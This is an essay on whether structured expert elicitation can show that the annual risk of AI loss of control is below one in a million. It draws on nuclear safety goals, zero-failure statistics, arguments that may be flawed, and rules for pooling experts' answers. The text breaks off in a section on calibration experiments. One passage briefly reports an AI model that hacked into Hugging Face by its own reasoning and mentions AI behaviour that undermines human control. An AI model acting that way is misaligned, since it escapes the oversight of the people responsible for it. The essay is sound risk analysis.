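# Structured expert elicitation as evidence for very low AI catastrophe probabilities

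## The one-in-a-million target and what structured elicitation is

Structured expert elicitation is a documented procedure for selecting specialists, questioning them and combining their answers into probabilities with stated uncertainty. Engineers and regulators use it when they need a probability for a decision but have too few past events to calculate one. For example, they might estimate how often a strong earthquake will strike a reactor site, or how likely a type of pipe is to burst when none has burst before. The results are still judgements, but unlike with informal questioning, an outsider can see who gave which answer, on what evidence, and how the organisers combined the answers.

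Many researchers worry about an AI accident called loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside human control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Some want developers to show, before they deploy a system, that the chance of this is extremely small, on the order of one in a million a year. Nobody can estimate that chance by counting past accidents, so expert elicitation is an obvious candidate. Nuclear power is the natural place to start because its regulators have worked with very small target numbers for half a century.

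### Where the very low numbers come from

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, at first reasoned from deliberately pessimistic assumptions about hypothetical accidents and left the remaining risk unquantified, according to Hossein Nourbakhsh's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, published by the NRC. In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority proposed setting an acceptable frequency for each size of radioactive release, measured in curies of iodine-131. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission's staff suggested that an accident causing a dose of more than 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid should happen less than once in a million reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which reviews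 reactor safety for the NRC, kept the one-in-a-million figure but applied it to accidents about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized jet airliner.

The 10^-6 target began as a statement of what people wanted. It was in circulation before October 1975, when the first method for calculating the risk of an ordinary light-water reactor appeared, so at first no one could check whether a reactor met it.

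After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the committee pressed for formal goals but conceded that many decisions would rest only or mainly on engineering judgement. Its 1980 trial proposal set the goal for a large-scale fuel melt at 10^-4 per reactor-year, a hundred times looser than the earlier figure. The committee doubted that anyone could demonstrate a much lower melt frequency with very high confidence, given sabotage, earthquakes and several things failing together. It therefore relied on both preventing melts and containing them. If melts happen at 10^-4 per reactor-year and containment fails in one melt out of a hundred, large releases happen at 10^-6 per reactor-year, and nobody has to defend a one-in-a-million claim about any single barrier.

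The NRC adopted the 10^-4 figure for core melts on a trial basis in 1983. Its final policy of 1986 omitted that figure and relied on health objectives, which said that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of prompt accidental death for people living within a mile of the plant, with a similar limit for cancer within ten miles. The same policy proposed a guideline for further study, that the mean frequency of a large radioactive release should stay below one in a million per year of reactor operation. The NRC (1998) reported that its staff had concluded in 1993 that they could not develop the guideline as proposed; it was stricter than the health objectives it was meant to support. The one-in-a-million figure remained as a goal for new reactor designs, and 10^-4 for core damage stayed in use as a subsidiary goal. An NRC policy paper describes the safety goals as generic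 guidance and not as a basis for specific licensing decisions.

In its 1983 policy, the commission left sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material out of the goals because it saw no basis for measuring those risks. This exclusion makes the numbers harder to apply to AI, because an AI system working around its overseers looks more like sabotage than equipment failure.

International nuclear standards add a second idea, practical elimination. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's design standards, a designer may treat an accident condition as practically eliminated if it is physically impossible, or if one can say with a high level of confidence that it is extremely unlikely to arise. Only the second route needs a probability, and the agency's guidance warns against claiming practical elimination on a low calculated frequency alone. The designer must also identify features of the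 plant that prevent the accident. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilities for the rest. They argue that AI should do the same but at present cannot, because developers do not understand their models well enough to give strong guarantees. If that is right, AI developers would have to rely on a probability where other industries rely partly on physics and design.

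### Russell's comparison

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, has applied nuclear safety reasoning to AI. In Whitworth's interview with him, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, he reasoned that if one in ten million a year is an acceptable chance of a meltdown, the acceptable chance of human extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. In the Munich talk reported in Koch's *Germansplaining*, he instead gave one in a million a year for a meltdown and one in 100 million for extinction. He told Handelsblatt (2026) that the acceptable level for extinction would presumably be "zero".

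The worse an outcome is, the lower the probability of it that a society should accept. Governments should therefore set an acceptable level for each type of consequence, as Russell urged in NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. The developer would have to show before deployment that the risk of losing control is below that threshold.

| Event | Tolerated frequency | Whose figure |
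| --- | --- | --- |
| Large-scale core melt | 10^-4 per reactor-year | NRC, 1983 trial policy |
| Large radioactive release | 10^-6 per reactor-year | NRC, 1986, proposed for study |
| Meltdown | 10^-7 per year | Russell, in Whitworth |
| Meltdown | 10^-6 per year | Russell, in Koch |
| Human extinction | 10^-8 to 10^-9 per year | Russell, in Whitworth |
| Human extinction | 10^-8 per year | Russell, in Koch |

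The American goal for a meltdown is a hundred to a thousand times looser than Russell's figures. One in a million was the figure for a large release, after the containment had also failed. This barely weakens the moral argument, but it matters to anyone who cites nuclear power as an industry that has shown its meltdown risk to be one in a million, because the NRC's own advisers doubted that anyone could show this.

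Russell puts the extinction figure ten to a hundred times below the meltdown figure, which is a surprisingly small reduction. If a bad reactor accident kills a thousand people and society tolerates a one-in-a-million chance of it each year, then keeping expected deaths the same for an accident that kills eight billion requires a chance of about one in eight trillion a year. The reactor committee's 1980 proposal went further than keeping expected deaths the same, since it gave somewhat more weight to a rare accident with many early deaths than to the same deaths spread over many small accidents. But a target of one in eight trillion is about as usable as a target of zero, because no panel of experts could tell the two apart.

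A limit of one in a million a year for loss of control is therefore a lenient version of what Russell asks for, partly because losing control need not end in extinction. It is a fair test because if elicitation cannot support 10^-6, it cannot support the stricter figures either.

### What counts as losing control, and why there is no record of it

The definition of loss of control given above follows the 2025 Singapore Consensus, an international agenda for AI safety research. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compared the definitions in circulation and found no agreed meaning. The International AI Safety Report, a synthesis backed by about thirty governments, shares the condition that there is no clear path to regaining control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible. A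 bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Congress uses a much broader definition, which includes a system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended. Stix and colleagues place scenarios on two scales, how severe the harm is and how hard it is to stop, and divide them into "deviation" (some harm, fairly easy to contain), "bounded" loss of control (great damage, containable with great difficulty) and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as human extinction.

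Whether a failure record exists depends on the definition. Under the senators' wording, one already does. Gardels's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* describes how an OpenAI model, by its own reasoning, hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Under the Singapore wording, the same break-in is at most a precursor, a lesser event that could have developed into the accident of concern, because people still decide whether that model runs. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, likewise treat behaviour that undermines human control as an early warning of loss of control, and add that such behaviour is already a major obstacle to safety testing. Precursors are therefore not scarce, but there is no observed rate at which they develop into actual loss of control.

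The lack of recorded cases does little to show that AI is safe. AI systems capable of escaping control permanently are new or do not exist yet, and each generation differs from the last, so ten years without a catastrophe from older models are weak evidence about the next one. At the strict end of the scale, nobody would be left to record the first case. Touzet and colleagues describe the uncertainty as mostly epistemic, which means it comes from a lack of knowledge. Aleatory uncertainty, by contrast, comes from the randomness of a process one understands, such as rolling a fair die. They attribute the epistemic uncertainty to the missing historical data, outside researchers' lack of access to the models, and a training process that fits billions of parameters to data without producing a blueprint of the system's internal logic.

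Even the moment of failure may be hard to date. In Gardels's account, Russell describes a "loss-of-control transition" without a sharp edge. He also describes an earlier, less visible transition, when the time left before control is lost becomes shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem. Most of the people Russell talks to think this earlier point has passed. A yes-or-no question to a panel has to set a cutoff somewhere in this process.

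### Per year, by when, and for whom

Public estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe often don't specify the time period or conditions they cover, and these can matter more than any other difference between estimates. Whitworth lists estimates from company heads: 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google, 20% from Elon Musk, and 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic. These are far above one in a million, but they aren't directly comparable with it. Russell explained to Handelsblatt that such figures give the chance of extinction if the companies succeed in building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least equal to humans in every respect. The figures also have no time limit.

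In Koch's report, Russell divides the one-in-ten risk that some chief executives concede by a tolerable risk of one in 100 million and concludes that the world is off by a factor of ten million. In Whitworth's interview, the factor is only 100,000 to a million, although the thresholds are the same or stricter. Those smaller factors fit an actual risk of about one in a thousand per year, which is roughly a 10% chance spread over a century. At the threshold of one in 100 million, the two versions of the argument differ by a factor of a hundred, and switching from total risk to annual risk would account for all of that difference.

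If the annual probability *p* stays constant, the probability of at least one event in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*. An annual risk of 10^-6 adds up to about one in 13,000 over 75 years. A 10% chance over 75 years is equivalent to about 0.14% a year, some 1,400 times the one-in-a-million target. Assuming a constant probability simplifies the calculation, but the assumption is probably a poor one for AI because the danger may be concentrated in the few years around some advance in capability. An average taken over a century would then understate the risk in those years.

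The remaining unit to specify is the thing at risk. Nuclear goals apply to one reactor. With roughly 400 reactors running worldwide, a melt frequency of 10^-4 per reactor-year means a core melt somewhere about every 25 years, and a large-release frequency of 10^-6 means one every 2,500 years. An AI target could apply to a model, a developer or the whole world. If five developers each run a risk of one in a million a year, the world's risk can reach five in a million, so a regulator who wants to keep the world's risk at one in a million has to hold each developer to one in five million. For extinction, only the world figure counts, because one occurrence anywhere is enough, but a single developer can vouch at most for its own systems.

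### How an elicitation works

Where no frequency exists, an expert can only offer a subjective probability, which is a number for how strongly they believe something given what they know. This number is usually interpreted as a bet. Someone whose probability for rain tomorrow is 0.1 should think ten cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. Two informed people can hold different subjective probabilities without either making a logical error, but each person's own probabilities must be consistent (the chances of rain and no rain must add up to one). Over many forecasts, one can also check calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and what happens. For example, about a tenth of the events given a 10% probability should occur. For a single event at one in a million, the equivalent bet is a one-dollar ticket that pays a million dollars, but if the event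 is human extinction, nobody would be alive to collect.

An elicitation starts with a question worded so that two strangers would agree afterwards on whether the event had happened. The organisers might ask, "Within the next twelve months, will any AI system anywhere keep operating for thirty days against the efforts of its developer and its host government to stop it?" "How likely is loss of control?" is not precise enough, for the reasons above. The organisers then choose the experts, ideally by written criteria and from several disciplines, and send them all the same dossier of evidence. In a training session, the experts practise expressing uncertainty in numbers and learn about common errors such as overconfidence, which means stating ranges narrower or probabilities more extreme than the outcomes justify.

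Each expert then answers in private, so that the most senior expert's answer does not sway the others. For an uncertain quantity such as a yearly accident frequency, the organisers usually ask for quantiles: a low value that the expert thinks the truth has only a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These give much more information than a single best guess. Suppose an expert's middle value is 10^-6 and high value is 10^-4. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, as risk analysts commonly assume, the expert's mean is about 5 × 10^-5, fifty times the middle value, because the small chance of a much higher frequency dominates the average. The NRC wrote its large-release guideline in terms of the mean, so this expert's estimate is far above the one-in-a-million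 target even though the middle value equals it.

The group then sees all the answers, usually without names, and discusses why they differ. Sometimes two experts have just read the question differently. Afterwards everyone revises in private, and the organisers combine the results using a method that can decide the outcome. A linear pool takes the weighted arithmetic average of the experts' probabilities. A geometric pool takes the weighted geometric average, which gives a single high estimate far less influence. If nine experts say one in a million and a tenth says 1%, then with equal weights the linear pool gives about one in a thousand and the geometric pool about one in 400,000. The first result misses the one-in-a-million target by a factor of a thousand, while the second is within a factor of three of it. This is one reason the last step, documentation, has to cover the individual answers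 and the reasons for them as well as the final figure.

The named methods are variations on this sequence. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts who never meet answer questionnaires anonymously over several rounds, so they can change their minds without embarrassment. Between rounds, a coordinator sends them a summary of the group's answers and arguments. The answers tend to converge, but this may be as much because experts move toward the middle of the group as because they learn anything new. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) has experts estimate privately, discuss their differences and estimate privately again before the organisers average the second round. The SSHAC process, named after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, which designed it for nuclear sites, has a technical team build a distribution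 that represents the range of defensible views among informed specialists. Roger Cooke's Classical Model weights experts by how well they do on seed questions, whose answers the organisers already know or soon will.

Suppose a panel follows this procedure carefully and reports a one-in-a-million chance per year of losing control of AI. A regulator can verify from the file that the organisers followed the procedure and that the experts meant what they said, but nobody can check the estimate against outcomes, because that would take on the order of a million years. What would make the estimate credible evidence about AI, and not just an accurate record of what the experts believed?

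## What logic and arithmetic allow a very low estimate to show

A panel's one-in-a-million estimate could be credible because the panel has been right before, because its argument is good, or because its members agree. Arithmetic limits how much each reason can support the estimate, however able and honest the experts are.

### How long a track record would have to be

Suppose an event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials. The chance that it never happens is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so a long run without the event is evidence against large values of *p*. Statisticians usually set the upper limit on *p* at the value that would produce such a run only 5% of the time, which is close to 3/*n* for large *n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting series of operations without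 a death. A surgeon with 100 such operations can say with 95% confidence that the death rate is below about 3%, but not that it is much lower.

Bringing the limit down to 10^-6 takes about three million trials. The world's roughly 400 reactors would have to run for 7,500 years to reach three million reactor-years. For an expert, a trial is a question they answered with "one in a million" and whose outcome is now known. Three million trials are enough only if none of the events happens. If one does, the number needed rises to about 4.7 million. Answering three million questions at one a minute, forty hours a week, would take the expert 24 years.

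Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, reviewed 33 studies that used Cooke's Classical Model. Each panel had between seven and seventeen seed questions, and most had ten. If each question counts as a trial, ten trials without an event put the 95% upper limit on the event's probability at 26%.

The seed questions in these studies don't test small probabilities. Experts typically give a range that they expect to contain the true value nine times out of ten. On ten questions, a well-calibrated expert would have three or more true values fall outside the ranges 7% of the time, and five or more 0.2% of the time. Counting these misses is a sensible way to catch people whose ranges are far too narrow. But ten questions would rarely expose an expert whose "one in a million" events really happen once in a thousand, because 99% of the time none of the ten events would happen.

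Engineers ran into the same problem when they began putting computers in control of aircraft. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail with probability 10^-9 in a ten-hour flight. Waiting for a single failure would take over a million years with one unit on test, and 114 years with ten thousand units. Fixing faults as they turn up doesn't shorten the wait much, because the common faults turn up first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give test data for a command and control system whose failures became less than four times as rare after about twelve times as much testing. They accepted that such targets could be sensible, but objected that nobody could show that a given aircraft met them. A target of 10^-9 per hour seems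 reasonable, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over thirty years.

Software is cheap to test, and an AI developer could afford three million trial runs of a model, but whether that is enough depends on how often the model is used. By Butler and Finelli's figures, if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, a little over a year of testing is enough to reach 10^-9. If it receives ten inputs a second, testing takes over a million years. A popular AI model is more like the second system. If people and programs call it a billion times a year, an annual risk of 10^-6 requires a failure probability of at most 10^-15 per call, and confirming that would take 3 × 10^15 runs without a failure.

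The runs would also have to resemble real use. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that faster computers have made very long simulated tests possible, but add that the doubt then moves to whether the test equipment, and the check that decides if an output is correct, can be trusted. This is the main difficulty with loss of control, because nobody can safely give a model three million real chances to escape.

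A Bayesian would object that the rule of three ignores everything known before the trials. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, consider a new X-ray contrast agent that 167 patients have taken without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%. But the old agent caused reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and a doctor would expect the new one to be roughly similar. Winkler and colleagues express that expectation as a prior equivalent to having seen 0.042 reactions in 28 patients. Adding the 167 patients without reactions gives 0.042 in 195, or about 0.02%, which is about 80 times lower than the rule-of-three limit.

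So background knowledge can justify a much lower estimate than the trials alone, but with AI, nearly all of the estimate would come from the background knowledge. One expert might have a prior equivalent to having seen one loss of control in a million years, and another a prior equivalent to one in a hundred years. After ten quiet years, the first expert's annual estimate falls from one in a million to one in 1,000,010, and the second's from 1% to 0.9%. They still disagree by a factor of about nine thousand. Choosing a "neutral" prior doesn't help, because several priors could be called neutral. For ten trials with no events, Winkler and colleagues found upper limits ranging from almost zero to 24%, depending on which of these priors the analyst picked. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*,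 point out that priors matter disproportionately for existential risk because there is so little evidence to correct them.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

An expert without a track record can still offer an argument, for instance a calculation showing that several safeguards would all have to fail together. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the probability of catastrophe only on the condition that the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the statement that the argument is sound, the probability one actually wants is

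P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a developer's argument puts the annual chance of losing control at 10^-9. Suppose also that one in a thousand arguments of this quality is flawed, and that if this one is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a hundred. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 10^-3 × 10^-2 = 10^-5, so the total risk is at least ten times the one-in-a-million target. Lowering the calculated figure from 10^-9 to 10^-15 would barely change the total, because almost all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

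Ord and colleagues collect rough evidence on whether one in a thousand is a fair figure for flawed arguments. One estimate suggests that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and a paper can be badly wrong without being retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1% to 2% of drug administrations, even though they have every reason to be careful. These are loose analogies, and a safety case that many hostile reviewers have read should do better than an average paper. But errors also occur in serious physics. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Their background theory was fine, but they applied it wrongly. Ord and colleagues therefore suggest estimating the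 chances of a wrong theory, a wrong model and a wrong calculation separately. If the theory, model and calculation are each right with probability 0.999, given that the ones before are right, the whole argument is right with probability 0.997.

Their main case is the safety of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, some people worried that it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis used the similar collisions that cosmic rays have been causing for billions of years to put the risk below 2 × 10^-9 per year of operation. The argument had about thirty steps. Even if each step had only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which is more than a million times larger than the risk it was supposed to bound.

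Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because even in a universe where planets are often destroyed, anyone alive would be on one that had survived. They corrected for this and obtained a limit of 10^-12 per year, lower than the original. Experts had missed a serious gap in an argument about the end of the world, but closing it did not reveal any danger.

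The worry about the Large Hadron Collider at CERN was black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists responsible for the safety analysis, spoke of probabilities below 10^-40. Ord and colleagues calculate how low the risk would have to be if society tolerated 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is flawed, would have to be below 1.5 × 10^-7. Even if the argument had only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they thought nobody had shown that it was.

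This last step seems too harsh on the physicists. A flaw in a proof of safety only returns people to what they had reason to believe before they saw the proof. Most physicists had little reason to expect a black hole that would swallow the Earth, so P(X | not A) could well have been tiny. AI developers can't give the same answer so easily. Without the safety argument for an advanced AI system, they would have to rely on the general opinion of people in the field, including company heads who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or 25%. Those are not annual figures, but an assumption of one in a hundred looks fairly mild in comparison.

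Extra uncertainty raises an estimate this close to zero because almost any alternative figure is higher. This answers the objection that uncertainty could just as well lower the estimate, which is right in general. Another objection is that no argument could ever establish safety, since every argument might be flawed. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument shrinks the problem. If two arguments each fail one time in a thousand and their failures are unrelated, both fail one time in a million. In the example above, this lowers the floor from 10^-5 to 10^-8, which would comfortably meet the target.

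The lower floor holds only if the two arguments are unrelated. Suppose both assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, and this assumption has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being false. The shared assumption alone brings the floor back up to 10^-6. Steps within a single risk model can depend on each other in the same way.

Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 article describes a related method that engineers can sometimes use to support a very low estimate. Good design practice and mathematical proof are evidence that a program has no faults of the relevant kind, rather than that it fails rarely. If there is a 99% chance that the program has no such faults, and a faulty version would fail once in ten thousand uses, the probability of failure per use is 10^-2 × 10^-4 = 10^-6. Both numbers are achievable for a simple device such as a reactor's emergency shut-down system, which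 in principle needs only a few lines of code. AI developers don't understand their large models well enough to offer a comparable proof.

If an expert's estimate of one in a million is meant as an overall judgement, it should already allow for the chance that they are mistaken. The formula is still a useful check, because it shows how small the expert must think that chance is. An expert who gives 10^-6 as an overall estimate, and believes the risk would be 1% if their argument failed, is claiming that the argument has less than a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being wrong. The organisers can ask for that number directly and record it.

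In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) study an expert who makes a claim about a software system but isn't fully certain of it. Suppose the expert is 99.9% sure that the annual failure probability is at most 10^-6 and says nothing about the remaining 0.1%. On the most cautious reading, the failure probability could be as high as about one in a thousand.

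### One dissenter on a panel of ten

Agreement between experts might make up for the weakness of each one's evidence, but how much depends on the rule that combines their answers. In the earlier example of nine experts at 10^-6 and one at 10^-2, both the linear and geometric pools gave probabilities above the one-in-a-million target. If the nine say 10^-7 instead, the linear pool stays at about 10^-3, but the geometric pool, which averages the exponents, falls to 10^-6.5, or about 3 × 10^-7, so the developer meets the target only under the geometric rule.

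| Panel | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nine experts at 10^-7, one at 10^-2 | 10^-3 | 3 × 10^-7 |
| Five experts near 10^-6, one at 10^-4 | 1.8 × 10^-5 | 2.3 × 10^-6 |
| Five experts near 10^-6, one at 10^-8 | 8.8 × 10^-7 | 4.8 × 10^-7 |
| Nine experts at 10^-2, one at 10^-40 | 9 × 10^-3 | 1.6 × 10^-6 |

The two middle rows come from Brothers (2005), in *Review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the Draft NUREG Report*, which assessed an elicitation about burst pipes in reactors. Brothers defends the geometric pool for small probabilities, arguing that a combined figure should reflect what most of the panel thinks, with some allowance for the minority. A linear pool lets one high answer outweigh all the others. Panels try to stop one forceful person from dominating the discussion, so Brothers argues that it makes little sense to let the same person dominate the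 arithmetic. This has been a problem in seismic studies. Brothers adds that following an outlier who is wrong can waste money on needless precautions.

The case for the linear pool is that if one of the ten experts is right and nobody knows which, each has a one-in-ten chance of being right, and the ordinary rules of probability give the linear average. This average has the same form as the argument-failure formula, with a 10% chance that the nine have overlooked whatever the tenth has seen. Brothers accepts that simple averages often do as well as more complicated methods, but doubts that all panel members are equally expert on every question.

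Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives another reason to use the geometric (or logarithmic) pool when experts have read the same evidence. This pool is externally Bayesian, which usually means that if new evidence arrives and everyone interprets it alike, the result is the same whether the update comes before or after the organisers combine the experts' answers. This is an advantage for ordinary probabilities. It hardly matters for very small ones, because new evidence multiplies every expert's answer by nearly the same factor and the linear pool then behaves almost as well.

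The last row of the table shows a weakness of the geometric pool that its defenders mention less often. Nine experts put the chance of disaster at 1% a year, but a single colleague, as sure of safety as Mangano was about black holes, pulls the pooled estimate down to 1.6 in a million. If one expert answered zero, the pooled estimate would be zero. The geometric pool therefore also lets one person decide the result, if that person is extremely confident that nothing will go wrong. That seems the worse of the two faults if the aim is to guard against a catastrophe.

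Under either rule, the pooled result lies between the lowest and highest answers. A panel can therefore report one in a million only if at least one member already believes the probability is that low.

Some Bayesian methods for combining estimates can give a result outside the range of the individual estimates. Brothers describes weather forecasters who each give a 55% chance of rain when the starting assumption was 50%. If they have independent information, two of them together justify 60%, and ten justify about 90%. The same method can produce very low probabilities. If ten experts each put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, the starting probability is 50%, and their information is treated as independent, the odds of one to nine are multiplied together ten times. The combined probability is about 3 × 10^-10, far below what any of the experts believes. If the starting probability had been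 10%, their answers would have added no information and the result would have stayed at 10%. AI experts mostly read the same papers and look at the same models, so the assumption of independence would be hard to defend.

Unequal weights can also change the answer. The Classical Model uses a linear pool in which an expert who does badly on the seed questions can get a weight of zero. According to Colson and Cooke, when each expert kept the same weight on every question, the model gave all the weight to one expert in 15 of the 33 studies. In the panel of ten above, dropping the dissenter lowers the result from 10^-3 to 10^-7, based on ten seed questions that cannot distinguish a good one-in-a-million judgement from a bad one.

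### Putting a number on ignorance

All of this assumes that a single probability can represent each expert's opinion. Lohn thinks it can't for AI catastrophe, because most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance and very little from chance. Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which one has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The *belief* in a star, which is how strongly the evidence supports rolling one, is 1/6, because one side in six is known to have a star. The *plausibility*, which is how far the evidence leaves a star possible, is 4/6, because only two sides are known to be blank. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three sides seen has a star.

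When the method is applied to AI, each expert gives three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and plausibility is C + I. Lohn calculates the probability as C / (C + N), which leaves out ignorance.

An expert with C = 10^-9, N = 0.001 and everything else assigned to ignorance has an implied probability of 10^-9 / (0.001 + 10^-9), almost exactly one in a million, and a plausibility of 0.999. This expert meets the target while reporting almost no evidence that AI is safe. A second expert with C = 10^-6, N = 0.999999 and no ignorance gives the same probability but has a plausibility of one in a million. A regulator who asked only for a probability could not tell the two experts apart.

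The example also shows a weakness in the conversion. Lohn notes that from a Bayesian point of view ignorance acts like a prior of 0.5. Taking this literally and splitting the first expert's ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe gives a probability of about 0.5, so the same three numbers yield either one in a million or one in two, depending on the convention. Combining experts requires further conventions. For two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe, Lohn's worked examples give a combined belief of 0.03, 0.04 or 0.32, depending on whether the rest of each opinion counts as ignorance or as certainty of safety, and on how the rule treats disagreement. Lohn describes this variety as an important shortcoming.

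A more basic Bayesian reply is that anyone deciding whether to allow a system has to weigh the possible loss against the benefit, which requires a single probability. Given an interval from 10^-9 to 0.999, a regulator could justify approving almost anything by using the lower end or rejecting everything new by using the upper end. Choosing a point in between would mean using a single probability after all. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses the *Challenger* space shuttle as a comparison to argue similarly that rough expert probabilities are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is one of the options.

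Reporting only a cautious limit can also understate a risk, as Winkler and colleagues show with the case of Smith's newborn daughter, Casey. She was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after some 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's upper limit for the rate of false alarms put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%. Using the average of the full distribution, which is the right input for this calculation, put it at 5.3%, about three times as high.

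Some Bayesians go further and say that probability is the only coherent way to express uncertainty. The essay *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* mentions Cox's theorem, by which any way of measuring uncertainty that obeys a few reasonable-sounding rules is equivalent to probability. But the theorem assumes that one number is enough to describe how credible a statement is, and Lohn rejects that assumption.

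The Bayesians seem right about how to make the decision, but Lohn seems right about what experts should give the decision-maker. To show that the risk is at most one in a million, rather than just believe it, a developer has to bring the plausibility of catastrophe down to 10^-6. This requires evidence that justifies a certainty of at least 0.999999 that no catastrophe will happen. Lohn also suggests multiplying an expert's certainties by the expert's reliability and assigning the difference to ignorance. If an expert is perfectly confident but only 99.9% reliable, the plausibility cannot fall below one in a thousand, which is also the most cautious reading of an expert who is 99.9% sure.

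### Why lottery odds are different

People routinely accept tiny probabilities without an expert panel or a safety case. In a lottery where players choose six numbers out of 49, for example, a ticket has about a 1 in 14 million chance of winning the jackpot. Ord and colleagues use lotteries to show that their argument doesn't rule out very low probabilities.

The lottery figure is supported by a known mechanism and a long record. The machine is equally likely to draw any of the 13,983,816 possible combinations. If ten million tickets go into each draw, 300 draws amount to three billion trials and should produce about 200 jackpots, so a serious error in the odds would soon show up in the accounts. Even a flaw in the argument would barely change the estimate. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the draw is rigged, an ordinary player still has no reason to think it is rigged in their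 favour, so their chance of winning stays about the same. A flaw in an argument that AI is safe, however, would make catastrophe more likely.

Engineers sometimes estimate very small probabilities without a long record by multiplying larger ones. If each of three flight computers breaks down on one flight in a thousand, and their breakdowns are unrelated, all three break down on one flight in a billion. This is reasonable for hardware that fails through wear, because the one-in-a-thousand rates come from measurement. Butler and Finelli argue that it doesn't carry over to software, where even separately written programs may fail on the same inputs. The result also depends on how accurate the multiplied numbers are. Beard and colleagues describe two attempts to estimate the risk that research on more transmissible influenza would start a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory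 infection by the chance of a further biosecurity failure, but their results differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

People make other everyday judgements without calculation, such as ignoring the chance that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues say that one can ignore this chance because there is no plausible way for it to happen, and because *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world. This also answers the worry that any sufficiently terrible story could stop people from doing anything. Loss of control is different because researchers have described ways in which it could happen, some of the precursors have already occurred, and hardly anyone believes that leaving an advanced system switched off is as likely to cause it as switching it on.

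## Experiments on how people judge extreme probabilities

It takes millions of answered questions to confirm that someone's one-in-a-million estimates are accurate, but a few hundred can be enough to refute them. An experimenter collects every answer that people gave at odds of a million to one and counts the wrong ones. If the odds were right, a few hundred such answers would almost certainly include no errors.

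### Odds of a million to one

In *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave students 106 questions with two possible answers each. In one experiment, each question named two causes of death, and the students picked the more common one and then stated the odds that they were right. Odds of 3:1 mean being right three times out of four, and odds of 1,000,000:1 mean being wrong about once in a million.

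*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) later reported that the students were reasonably well calibrated up to odds of about 3:1. Their accuracy hardly improved as the odds they gave rose from 3:1 to 100:1.

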